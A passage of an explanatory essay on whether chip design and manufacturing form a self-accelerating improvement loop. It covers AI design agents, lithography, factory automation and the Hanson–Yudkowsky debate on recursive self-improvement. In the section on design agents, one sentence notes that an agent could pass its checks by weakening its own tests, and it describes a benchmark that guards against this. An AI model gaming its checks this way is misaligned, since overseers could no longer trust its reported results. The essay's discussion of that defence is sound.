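Engineers therefore combine several methods. They simulate the design on selected inputs and use formal tools to prove that some properties hold for every input. They also emulate the chip before it exists by running real software on special hardware that imitates the design. Synopsys (2026) describes emulation models of up to 20 billion gates for AMD's MI455X, an AI processor.

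People in the industry call this checking verification, and often estimate as a rule of thumb that it makes up more than half of the total cost. The incentive to check is clear. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a set of masks for one of the newest manufacturing processes costs over $30 million, and nobody can patch a finished circuit like software.

The first version of a chip still usually needs changes. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA, only 14% of custom-chip projects could put their first version into production unchanged, down from 24% two years earlier. Many of the other first versions worked well enough to test but had a fault that required new masks. Verification tools have improved a great deal, so the difficulty of checking designs has probably grown even faster.

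A design can also pass all the standard tests and still be wrong. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a message-signing circuit that an AI agent designed under human review. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose logic and wiring engineers can configure after manufacture. The signing method generates a candidate signature, rejects it if any of its numbers are too large, and tries again. The circuit was supposed to check all 256 numbers in each list, but it decided whether to reject the candidate before the memory delivered the last one or two. None of the standard tests included a candidate whose only oversized number came at the end. The team found the fault by signing random messages and comparing every result, byte for byte, with a reference program. The corrected approach to testing then missed no faults in 301,343 signings.

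### The AlphaChip dispute

Placement programs handled small gates well, but engineers often spent weeks positioning the larger memory blocks by hand. Google wanted AlphaChip, which is trained on earlier chips, to replace that work. In *Nature* in 2021, Google's researchers reported that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat engineers' layouts on power, performance and area.

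Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing and a commercial tool generally did better than their version. They also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial tool, which the paper had not made clear. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, argued that outsiders could not check the comparison with human designers because Google had kept its TPU blocks private.

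Google's researchers replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had skipped the practice on earlier chips, which was the main point of the method. They added that the group had used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on older chip technology. They said the starting positions made little difference. They also noted that Google had used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of TPUs. *Nature* investigated the complaints about Google's paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

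The reply seems right that testing AlphaChip without prior practice wasn't fair. Google's continued use of the layouts is also good evidence that they work, but a well-tuned older method might have done as well in the same time. Settling that would take a public comparison, with prior practice for AlphaChip and similar computing power for every method.

### OpenAI's chip and AMD's

OpenAI's models work at an earlier design stage, on the RTL. In early 2025, the company began using GPT-4o to help design Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models, developed with the chip company Broadcom. *AI Begins to Optimize the "Brain" of Chips* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, gives the example of a new multiplier that took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced the area of logic cells by about 13% in one of the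 chip's two main computing units and 10% in the other. Engineers confirmed these improvements while testing the manufactured chip.

It is harder to tell how much time the models saved. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos count about 16 months in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), starting from when the company first hired the team. Both are fast for a new chip, but nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

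In tests on three public AI models, Jalapeño at its peak did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt of rated power as the chips OpenAI compared it with. Smaller arithmetic circuits can explain only part of that gain. OpenAI attributes most of it to an architecture that its engineers planned around language models, with data kept close to where the chip uses it.

OpenAI then tried the same approach on AMD's designs and published the results in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026). AMD's engineers had already optimized the circuits heavily, but the models rewrote the RTL and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% in important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, and by less than 10% in blocks of its next flagship CPU. The models used Synopsys's conventional tools to check that each rewritten circuit still did the same job and to estimate its savings.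 ifeng reports that AMD put some of the changes into designs it had recently sent for manufacture and saved others for later versions.

These gains are estimates from design tools, and OpenAI has published no measurements from finished AMD chips. The 14% is the best result for individual blocks, so the whole GPU will improve by less. Still, AMD was willing to risk expensive masks on some of the changes, which is better evidence than a benchmark score.

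OpenAI says the work took under five months, when it would normally take about a year. That makes this part of the job at least 2.4 times as fast. If a two-year project included one such year and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would now take 17 months, or be about 1.4 times as fast.

OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors, in 9,881 scored runs. On one, GPT-6.2 Astra's average score for improving the existing RTL was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. The models scored even higher when they wrote a processor from a specification, partly because they could leave out features that a real customer might want, such as performance counters. The company plans stricter requirements for this reason.

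OpenAI's models helped design Jalapeño, a chip that will run OpenAI's models, which brings the loop close to self-application. But in August the second version was already deep in development, while the company planned to start deploying the first by the end of the year. So the models that helped with the second chip were presumably running mostly on other companies' hardware.

### From a page of instructions to a layout

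In 2026 several groups reported agents that carried out every step of chip design up to the layout. Krishna and colleagues argue that agents have to cover all the steps, because otherwise the ones they leave out limit the total gain (Amdahl's law). Their agent, Design Conductor, took a small processor from a 219-word specification to a layout in 12 hours. The design reached 1.48 GHz, slightly below the 1.6 GHz target, and was about as fast as a cheap Intel processor from 2011.

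In a short but precise specification, people chose the instruction set, a five-stage design, the connections to memory and the timing of signals. They also gave the agent a trusted simulator of the same instruction set, called Spike, and told it to make the processor's behaviour match the simulator's. The agent ran programs on both and compared the results. In one case, the processor changed the wrong register because it had fetched the instruction after a jump and failed to discard it. The agent traced the mistake and fixed it.

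Other mistakes showed a weaker grasp of hardware. The agent once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter path through the circuit, as if a chip ran its code line by line. The timing tools showed this was wrong. When the specification left out a limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide it.

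They had done that work in December 2025. A new version of the agent, using models released the following April, spent 80 hours on a harder job, designing a circuit that compresses the data a language model stores about the text it has already read. It started from a published algorithm and about a page of instructions. People specified the target FPGA, the clock rate and the number formats, and told the agent to skip error handling. The agent worked out the architecture itself. But the team had few servers for simulation, so the agent tested the full language model on a context of only 64 tokens, roughly 50 words. For a separate adder, Krishna and colleagues report 918,000 test cases, a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs.

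*ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) went further towards a complete chip. Given a written specification, its agents designed a processor with memory, a timer and several connections to outside devices. No person intervened after the start. Over 16 sessions the agents fixed 12 recorded problems, including errors in the startup program and in their own tests. The wiring program cut violations of the factory's rules from 82,385 to zero in seven passes. The final layout had about 224,000 logic cells and passed the standard physical checks, at a modest clock speed of 25 MHz.

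Nobody has yet manufactured Design Conductor's processor, and it can't go to a factory as it stands because its layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes eleven AI-assisted designs that were sent for fabrication, but mentors and professional engineers finalized nine of them. The other two came from students, who had a language model write and revise the RTL and used conventional tools to determine whether each revision was acceptable.

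Agents can also handle some analog circuits, where tiny electrical effects between neighbouring wires can ruin a design. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) reports that general-purpose coding agents designed three common types of circuit block, including an analog-to-digital converter, from specification to checked layout. A block took a day or two of computing.

Where people stayed involved, they mostly chose directions and approved results. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person suggested ideas such as running several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design and testing. In Park and colleagues' project, the developer was more closely involved, reviewing every output before it reached a simulator or a circuit board. About half of the outputs whose edits they tracked needed correcting.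 The agent succeeded at 85% of documentation tasks but only 50% of tasks that involved getting the design to work on hardware. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to missing information, because the evidence of a hardware fault was often in the physical device and not in any file the agent could read.

Agents are also still poor at writing some of the checks. Wang and colleagues had ChipOmni write formal statements of what 83 real designs should do, then planted faults in the designs. The statements caught 18.3% of the faults, compared with 10.2% when the underlying model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, worked alone. A stronger model might do better. An agent that can edit its own tests might also pass by weakening them, so *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design AI chips, tests each frozen design on inputs the agent hasn't seen and rejects it if the agent has changed any protected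 files.

Design Conductor had Spike as a reference to copy, much as Carlini's agents had GCC, and Park's team had a program that calculated the right signatures. In each case, people had already worked out what a correct answer was. For a chip that does something new, somebody has to write the reference first, and a mistake in it could end up in the chip even if every test passes.

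## Why do lithography and chip factories still need people?

The factory receives a finished chip layout as a set of patterns, at least one for each layer of the chip. It prints these patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by lithography. A machine called a scanner shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. Lenses shrink the image, usually to a quarter of its size, and focus it on the wafer, which is coated with resist, a film that changes chemically where light strikes it. A liquid then dissolves the exposed resist. Other machines etch the bare areas or add material to them, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer. Each new layer has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

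The narrowest evenly spaced lines that a scanner can print in one exposure are about this wide:

width = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k depends on the mask, the resist and the lighting, and cannot physically fall below 0.25. Immersion scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. If k is 0.3, they can print lines 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so at the same k it can print lines about 12 nanometres wide, even with an NA of only 0.33.

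Older chips help make newer ones. Computers calculate the mask patterns, and processors inside the scanner measure the wafer's position and steer it during exposure.

### From cut film to molten tin

As chip patterns outgrew hand-cut film, mask makers turned to computer-controlled beams of electrons. A conventional electron-beam writer draws one small shape at a time and has to build curves from many tiny rectangles, so a curved outline takes far longer than a straight one. Silicon Semiconductor's *Why the mask world is moving to curvilinear* explains that newer writers have hundreds of thousands of beams that switch on and off separately, and that their writing time depends only on the mask's area.

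Early factories often pressed a full-size mask against the wafer, and a speck of dirt on the mask spoiled the same spot on wafer after wafer. Steppers instead projected a reduced image onto one part of the wafer at a time. A tenfold reduction made the image of a speck ten times narrower. In today's scanners, the mask and the wafer move together past a slit of light.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors, including a reflective mask. Even the best mirrors lose about 30% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections, and the source has to be very bright. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes how lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a 200,000 °C plasma that emits the light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV scanners. Its most advanced systems weigh 180 tonnes,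 and an EUV machine costs around $250 million.

### Chips that correct the next masks

Even an expensive scanner blurs the pattern. Corners come out round, lines come out short, and each shape changes the light that falls on its neighbours. Mask makers therefore distort the mask so that the blurred image matches the intended pattern.

The usual method is optical proximity correction (OPC). A program splits the outline of every shape into short segments, simulates how the mask will print, and measures how far each printed edge is from its target. It then moves the segments and simulates again. Suppose a line prints 6 nanometres too short, and each nanometre added to it on the mask, measured at the scale of the final image, makes the printed line 2 nanometres longer. The program should lengthen the line on the mask by 3 nanometres. But that changes the light on the neighbouring lines, so their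 corrections become slightly wrong and the program has to repeat the calculation.

Inverse lithography starts with the desired print and searches for a mask that would produce it, even if the mask looks very different from the print. Many masks print almost the same thing, and none prints perfectly sharp corners, so there is no single answer to calculate. The program scores a mask by how far its simulated print is from the target, then keeps changing the mask to improve the score. An early version from 1981 flipped pixels at random and kept the changes that helped. The best masks often have curved shapes that an experienced engineer wouldn't have expected. Inverse lithography takes roughly ten times as much computing as OPC, and for years factories used it only on the hardest parts of a chip.

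Correcting the masks takes a lot of computing because a chip has trillions of shapes. Nvidia estimates that a set of masks can take 30 million hours of processor time, enough to keep 40,000 processors busy for about a month. It says 350 systems built with its H100 processor can replace 40,000 conventional ones. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, including the H100, has started using them to correct the masks for later chips.

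*Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this took so long. Simulating the light often takes about half the time in OPC, so by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast simulation would only double the overall speed. The team, from Nvidia and the research centre IMEC, also had to move the geometry onto graphics processors, which are bad at tasks where each shape needs different treatment. The move made the whole job 34 times as fast. An AI model that guesses a good starting mask then halved the number of repetitions and raised the speedup to 57 times.

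Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used some of the time that faster computers had saved them to correct each mask for slightly blurred focus as well as perfect focus. On test wafers, the patterns printed properly over a 35% wider range of focus than with conventional masks, which were corrected only for perfect focus. The improvement therefore came from the additional correction.

The team also had to decide where the program should not follow its usual rules. Near long power lines, for example, tiny changes to the mask had disproportionately large effects on the wafer, so the team switched off some corrections there.

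In this loop, the work grows as the tools improve. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that the computing needed for mask correction has risen faster than transistors have improved. Better chips have let factories make more difficult masks, but haven't made the work easier from one generation to the next.

### A factory that took less than a day

In 1970 Bill Harding, a manager at IBM's plant in East Fishkill, New York, decided to build a line that could turn a bare wafer into finished circuits in one day. Production lines then typically took over a month. For the memory chip he used as a test, machines worked on the wafer for less than 48 hours of that time, and it spent most of the rest waiting.

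Harding's group, Project SWIFT, removed some steps and shortened others. The line had five sealed sections, whose machines processed wafers one at a time. A monorail carried wafers between the sections and the lithography machine. A central computer tracked every wafer and reacted when a measurement went out of range. Between mid-1974 and early 1975 the line made five continuous runs, the longest lasting 12 days. It averaged 58 wafers a day and finished each in about 20 hours. The proportion of working chips eventually equalled the best the plant's ordinary line had achieved.

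SWIFT took 5 hours for each of the test chip's four rounds of lithography. The fastest factories now take about 19 hours per layer and the average factory takes 36, though their wafers are much larger and their processing is more complicated.

IBM's SWIFT line still needed a trained operator to line up each wafer with the mask, because that was the only step that was not fully automated. IBM trained 135 technicians, engineers and managers to operate the line. The line's main weakness was the reliability of its machines, so the designers used simple mechanisms and added places where wafers could wait during repairs.

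IBM had planned a larger line of the same kind to make circuits for its next generation of computers, but it cancelled those computers in 1975. Other companies could not buy a copy of the line because IBM had designed the processing equipment itself. Wu (1988), *The first automated semiconductor manufacturing system in the industry*, a report by the manager who ran the original line, did not become public for more than a decade. Some of the ideas still spread. An engineer who had worked on a later IBM line went to Hewlett-Packard and developed portable sealed wafer containers there, which took the industry 20 years to make standard, according to *Mihir on the History of Automation in the Semiconductor Industry*.

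Speed also has a cost. In a simple model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary in length,

total time / processing time = 1 / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 50% the job takes twice its processing time, and at 90% it takes ten times as long. A company that has paid $250 million for a scanner wants it busy nearly all the time, so it accepts queues. SWIFT ran at 83% of its designed capacity, where the formula gives a ratio of about 6, but its actual ratio was 20 hours to 14, or 1.4. It could do this because it made one product at a steady pace. A factory that makes many products, on machines that break down unpredictably, can't easily copy that.

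### What the staff of an automated factory do

By 2005 IBM was running a much larger automated factory in East Fishkill, and leading factories still work much the same way. Sealed pods, each holding up to 25 wafers, travel along overhead rails. Software sends each pod to its next machine, which follows a recipe, a stored list of settings such as temperature and gas flow. According to Automation World's *Making Every Chip Count*, the line kept running even when unattended. eWeek's *IBMs Chip Plant Elevates Automation* reports that the factory could start 525 wafers a day and that each took a month or longer to process.

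But IBM planned to staff the factory day and night, every day except Christmas. ITBusiness.ca's *FOUP! There it is* puts the number of new permanent jobs at about 1,000, alongside 600 machines. Hardly any of these people would have had to carry wafers. Much of the work in such a factory is repairing machines and raising the yield, the share of chips that work.

If defects fall at random, the yield is

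yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For a chip of one square centimetre, one defect per square centimetre gives a yield of 37%, and a tenth as many gives 90%. To get from the first figure to the second, engineers have to find out what causes each kind of defect. Any of several hundred operations could be responsible, and a mistake in one may have no visible effect until many steps later. If they can only test a fix on finished chips, they wait weeks for the result. Software can recognize a fault that resembles earlier ones, but a new process produces faults that nobody has seen before.

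Scanners need specialists to maintain and upgrade them. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025 from this work on machines it had already sold, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Its support engineers now use AI to diagnose machines and plan maintenance (ASML's *Annual Report 2025*), but ASML still needs more engineers as it sells more scanners. Its Japanese branch plans to grow from about 500 people to 700 by 2030, partly to support customers with the newest EUV machines, according to TECH+'s *ASMLジャパン設立25周年、日本市場の売上高が全体の5％に到達 高NA EUVと700人体制で次の成長へ* (2026).

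ASML also has to coordinate its suppliers, which numbered 5,100 in 2025. Its *2025 Annual Report* counted more than 44,000 employees and 535 systems sold that year, or about 82 employees for each system. This ratio overstates the work of building one machine, since many of these employees develop future models or maintain old ones, but it also leaves out everyone who works for the suppliers. ASML is preparing for more staff, with a new site that could eventually hold up to 20,000 workplaces (Hsiao, 2026, *ASML chooses Netherlands for major expansion after warning it could build abroad*).

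### Copying what nobody fully understands

Chipmakers usually develop a process in one factory and then transfer it to others. At first, Intel let engineers improve the process while setting up a new factory. By the time its chips had features one micrometre wide, yields were drifting apart because the factories had made different changes, and each factory had to relearn the same lessons. In the next generation, a reliability problem delayed one new factory by three months, and it took about a year to reach equivalent yields.

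Intel then introduced a rule called Copy Exactly. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Even air pressure had begun to affect the results, and the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had once had a catastrophic effect. Nobody could list every detail that mattered, so it was safer to also copy the ones that probably didn't.

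Engineers matched the old and new factories at four levels: first gas flows, temperatures and other inputs, then the results of each step, then small test circuits, and finally the finished chips. If a measurement differed, they had to find the cause. They were not allowed to compensate by changing another setting, because that could disturb something they weren't measuring.

The first two factories set up this way started with the same yields as the original. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, engineers needed to check only the few places where the copy might not be exact. Within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe.

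Many engineers disliked the rule because they had trained to make improvements. In a talk published by Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme (STVP, 2024), an Intel executive recalls that people at a meeting asked whether they could vote on it. He counted 21 of them and agreed, adding "I have 22 votes." Gasser (1998) supports the rule in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, arguing from Intel's earlier experience that uncontrolled innovation can limit output while a factory is starting up. These accounts all come from Intel, and the company changed other things between generations, so they can't show exactly how much the rule contributed.

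A copied factory also reproduces the original's faults, just as a screw reproduces the errors of the lathe that cut it. Once the factories matched, engineers could still make improvements, but they had to introduce each one at every site. Intel didn't use the rule for developing new processes, which requires people to try things no factory has done before.

### The engineers who went to Shenzhen

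Export controls prevent China from buying EUV scanners, so its factories can't copy a process that depends on them. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV scanner. Former ASML engineers had done much of the work, some of them under false names. People familiar with the project said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. China had been recruiting chip specialists from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000.

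The laboratory was also trying to spread this knowledge. About 100 recent graduates took apart components from older lithography machines and put them back together, while a camera filmed each desk. Anyone who successfully reassembled a component got a bonus.

The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. It filled nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The main obstacle was the optics. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make them, and the Chinese team had struggled to obtain anything as good. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

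This is fairly strong evidence that the engineers brought knowledge the team couldn't get from parts and patents alone. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge was tacit, because a former ASML engineer also knows facts that could be written down, such as which designs the company tried and abandoned. In addition, Reuters relied on anonymous sources for most of the story.

China has since moved faster with the older DUV technology than some forecasters expected. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale Chinese production of immersion DUV scanners in the mid-2030s. A month later, ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass production, with the first machines due at three Chinese chipmakers that year. The forecast may still be right about scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps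 examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) also describes the deployment as limited.

Progress on EUV has been slower. James reported that the prototype had still not made any chips as of August. In October a start-up called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production, with problems of power and long-term stability still to solve. A company product page quoted in EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* lists an output above 15 watts and more than 100 hours of continuous operation, though the page may describe a different model from the one displayed. Commercial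 EUV scanners use sources of several hundred watts, so at 15 watts each exposure would take at least ten times as long. Chip factories also run all year, and 100 hours is about four days.

### How long one round takes

If an advanced chip needs 80 rounds of lithography, a factory working at the average pace of 36 hours per round takes 120 days to finish a wafer. At the fastest pace, 19 hours per round, it takes 63 days.

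After a scanner is delivered, a new production line takes more than a year to get its first chips into shops, according to heise online. Buyers also have to wait for the scanner. Demand will probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and customers are already trying to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

A new kind of scanner can take decades to develop. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV did not appear until 2019. China may need less time, because its engineers know that the method works and have ASML's machines to study.

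Faster design doesn't shorten any of these delays. Suppose a company takes 18 months to design a chip and a factory takes 4 months to make it. If AI agents cut the design time to one month, the total falls from 22 months to 5, but even instant design would leave the 4 months in the factory. If the first version needs changes, the corrected one has to go through the factory again.

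## Did any of these loops speed up without more people?

Even with these delays, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a processor about every two years from the early 1970s until at least the mid-2010s, a trend known as Moore's law. Engineers used each generation of computers to design the next throughout that period, but the pace stayed about the same, and companies spent far more on research to keep it up. If the loop had been compounding, the doublings should have come faster or taken less work.

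### Eighteen times the effort

Four economists worked out how much more. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from the identity

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

They calculate the number of effective researchers from spending rather than headcount. For chips, they divide the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If the companies spent $1 billion in a year when that average was $50,000, they would have 20,000 effective researchers. The spending includes machines and materials, so a company that replaced half its engineers with equally expensive computers would still have the same number of effective researchers.

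A doubling every two years is a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold. If the 1971 number is set to 1, the identity gives

1971: 35% = 35% × 1

2014: 35% = 1.9% × 18

Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving roughly every ten years. If it had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and the number of transistors would have doubled every 40 days.

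Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold rise in research effort in the version they published in 2020, but the figure depends on whose research they count. Their estimates for the whole industry range from 8-fold to 26-fold. For Intel alone the rise is 347-fold, mostly because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. They took care to include early companies that later faded, such as Fairchild, because leaving them out would have overstated the rise. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the ideas. One way to allow for this is to raise effort to the power of 3/4, which turns an 18-fold rise into a ninefold one and still leaves a large fall in productivity.

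A more basic criticism is that doublings are the wrong thing to count. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. By 2014 a processor had about three million times as many transistors as in 1971, so one more doubling added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling did in 1971, for 18 times the research effort. Measured by transistors added, research had become about 165,000 times as productive. Bloom and colleagues grant part of this point and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

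Both calculations are correct, but doublings are the better unit for deciding whether a loop compounds, because Sunehag's test measures each improvement against the system that produced it. The chip loop had no recursive gain by that standard. Research rose 18-fold over 21 or 22 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before.

Computer tools for chip design got better, but the problems got harder faster, so productivity fell. Without simulation and automatic layout, the effort might have had to rise far more than 18-fold, or the doublings might have stopped.

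Bloom and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year. For the US economy as a whole it fell by a factor of 41 from the 1930s, because research effort rose 23-fold while growth slowed somewhat. The estimate for the whole economy is shakier than the one for chips because, unlike the chip estimate, it measures ideas by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) cites a critique by Alexey Guzey, who argues that nobody should use total factor productivity to measure innovation. According to the blog Nintil, Böing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and found a decline there too.

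### Engelbart's laboratory

An industry-wide average could hide a small group whose own loop ran much faster. Douglas Engelbart tried to create such a group. In a 1962 report for the Stanford Research Institute, he proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. His team built tools and then used them to build better ones. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, decades before most people had any of them.

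The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about Engelbart in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI system improving itself very quickly. Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone else he knew of to a runaway loop of tools improving tools. Engelbart understood what computers could do years before most people and had a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had never made the team radically more productive, even at making tools.

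Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of people's thinking a computer could help with. Cutting and pasting text is a great improvement on using a typewriter, but the writer still has to think of good sentences and arguments. A designer who thinks struggling with the typewriter is ten times as much of the work as it really is might expect a gain of 20% and get 2%. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a small laboratory gets most of its progress from outside. If it produces only 1% of the advances it uses, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up its progress by half a percent.

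These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody in the debate had measured how quickly Engelbart's team worked with and without its tools. Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring what a single paper left unstated. The team also broke up after it lost its funding, so it is hard to know how far the loop could have gone. Still, if the tools had been making each round of improvement much easier, the team would probably have pulled visibly ahead of other laboratories before the money ran out.

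### A program that rewrote its own rules

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, automated more of the loop. It could apply its heuristics, or rules of thumb, to other heuristics, including the ones that suggested changes. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to them.

Lenat used EURISKO to design circuits and to play Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. It became champion without having played against a person before. But most changes to a program break it, and according to Lenat, most of the thinking behind EURISKO went into writing rules that could usefully change themselves. He also pruned the heuristics it produced. Eventually it stopped finding enough new improvements, and he couldn't get it any further.

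In Traveller, a simulated battle can show which of two fleets is better. A new heuristic is much harder to judge, because its value depends on what it leads to many steps later. Lenat supplied some of that judgment through his pruning, so the loop never ran fully unattended.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that EURISKO lacked insight. It changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules, and there are far too many possible changes to search that way. Lenat thought it lacked everyday knowledge, which led him to start Cyc, a project to give computers a large store of it. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had ignored it. We can't tell from EURISKO alone which of them was right, because it had little insight and little knowledge.

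### Why were the loops weak?

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools using the tools themselves. It keeps the results secret until it can enter and dominate almost any industry. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He argued that tools have always aided other tools, often in cycles, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy by much for long. Ideas also leak to competitors, which spreads the gains.

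Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world. He explained it with k, a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In an improvement loop, it is how much further improvement each improvement brings about. His example was the kind of compiler that keeps searching until a time limit runs out. If the first round makes it 20% faster and k is 0.2, the gains are 20%, then 4%, then 0.8%, and so on, which add up to 25%. In general,

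total gain = first gain / (1 − k)

If k is 0.9, the total is ten times the first gain. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. An ordinary compiler has a k of zero, because it reaches its fixed point after one round and adds no new ideas.

He thought k had been low in past loops because human brains did the thinking and nobody could improve them. Evolution produced the brain, people used it to develop science, and science gave them the knowledge to solve particular problems. Improving the brain would help with every later step, while a computer mouse helps only near the end. An AI system that could rewrite its own algorithms would improve the part that does the thinking.

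Hanson didn't see why only changes to the mind should count as "recursive", since many innovations have given people new things they could deliberately improve. He also asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about productivity in making better tools that then help to make still better ones, which most office work doesn't involve.

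He used a bond to explain the difference. Someone who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year has a slightly higher income that doesn't grow. Their income grows exponentially only if they keep reinvesting the payments. He thought Engelbart and Lenat had each bought the equivalent of a bond that paid too little to buy many more.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart, EURISKO and Moore's law are good evidence that a cycle of tools improving tools does not have to accelerate. These cases are much weaker evidence about why the loops were weak, because nobody in any of them could make the researchers' brains faster or better, so we can't compare them with a case where someone did.

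The two men also disagreed about how to reason without such a comparison. Hanson preferred to rely on measured trends and on theories that had worked in familiar cases. He inferred from earlier jumps in growth, such as the beginnings of farming and industry, that the next one might lead to an economy that doubled every week to month. He expected many people and companies to share in such rapid growth, while Yudkowsky thought that one project might leave everyone else behind.

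*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that past trends in technology may not hold once the thinking itself speeds up, because they all come from a period when human brains stayed essentially the same. The paper adapts an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, but when the US central bank tried to use this by allowing more inflation, workers and employers came to expect it and the relationship broke down. Yudkowsky added that people who rely on past trends choose different ones. Ray Kurzweil extrapolated Moore's law, Hanson used economic revolutions, and one commenter used failed prophecies of a new world. The weakness of Yudkowsky's own approach is that it relies on quantities nobody can observe directly, such as the difficulty of the next invention.

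### Is Intel already a self-improving machine?

The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that self-improving superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of companies. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes his example of Intel, where large teams of people and computers design faster chips. Intel's engineers then use computers with those chips to run better simulations and automate more of the next design. But Intel's growth had slowed, as it had at most large technology companies.

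A company's growth is a poor measure of this loop. Intel might grow more slowly because it has already reached most of its customers, even if its chips are improving as fast as ever. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues are better evidence for Naam's conclusion than Intel's growth, because they compare research effort with improvements in the chips. Vinding adds that each company depends on the rest of the economy. With a million times as many programmers, the world would soon run short of hardware and energy, so the question is whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

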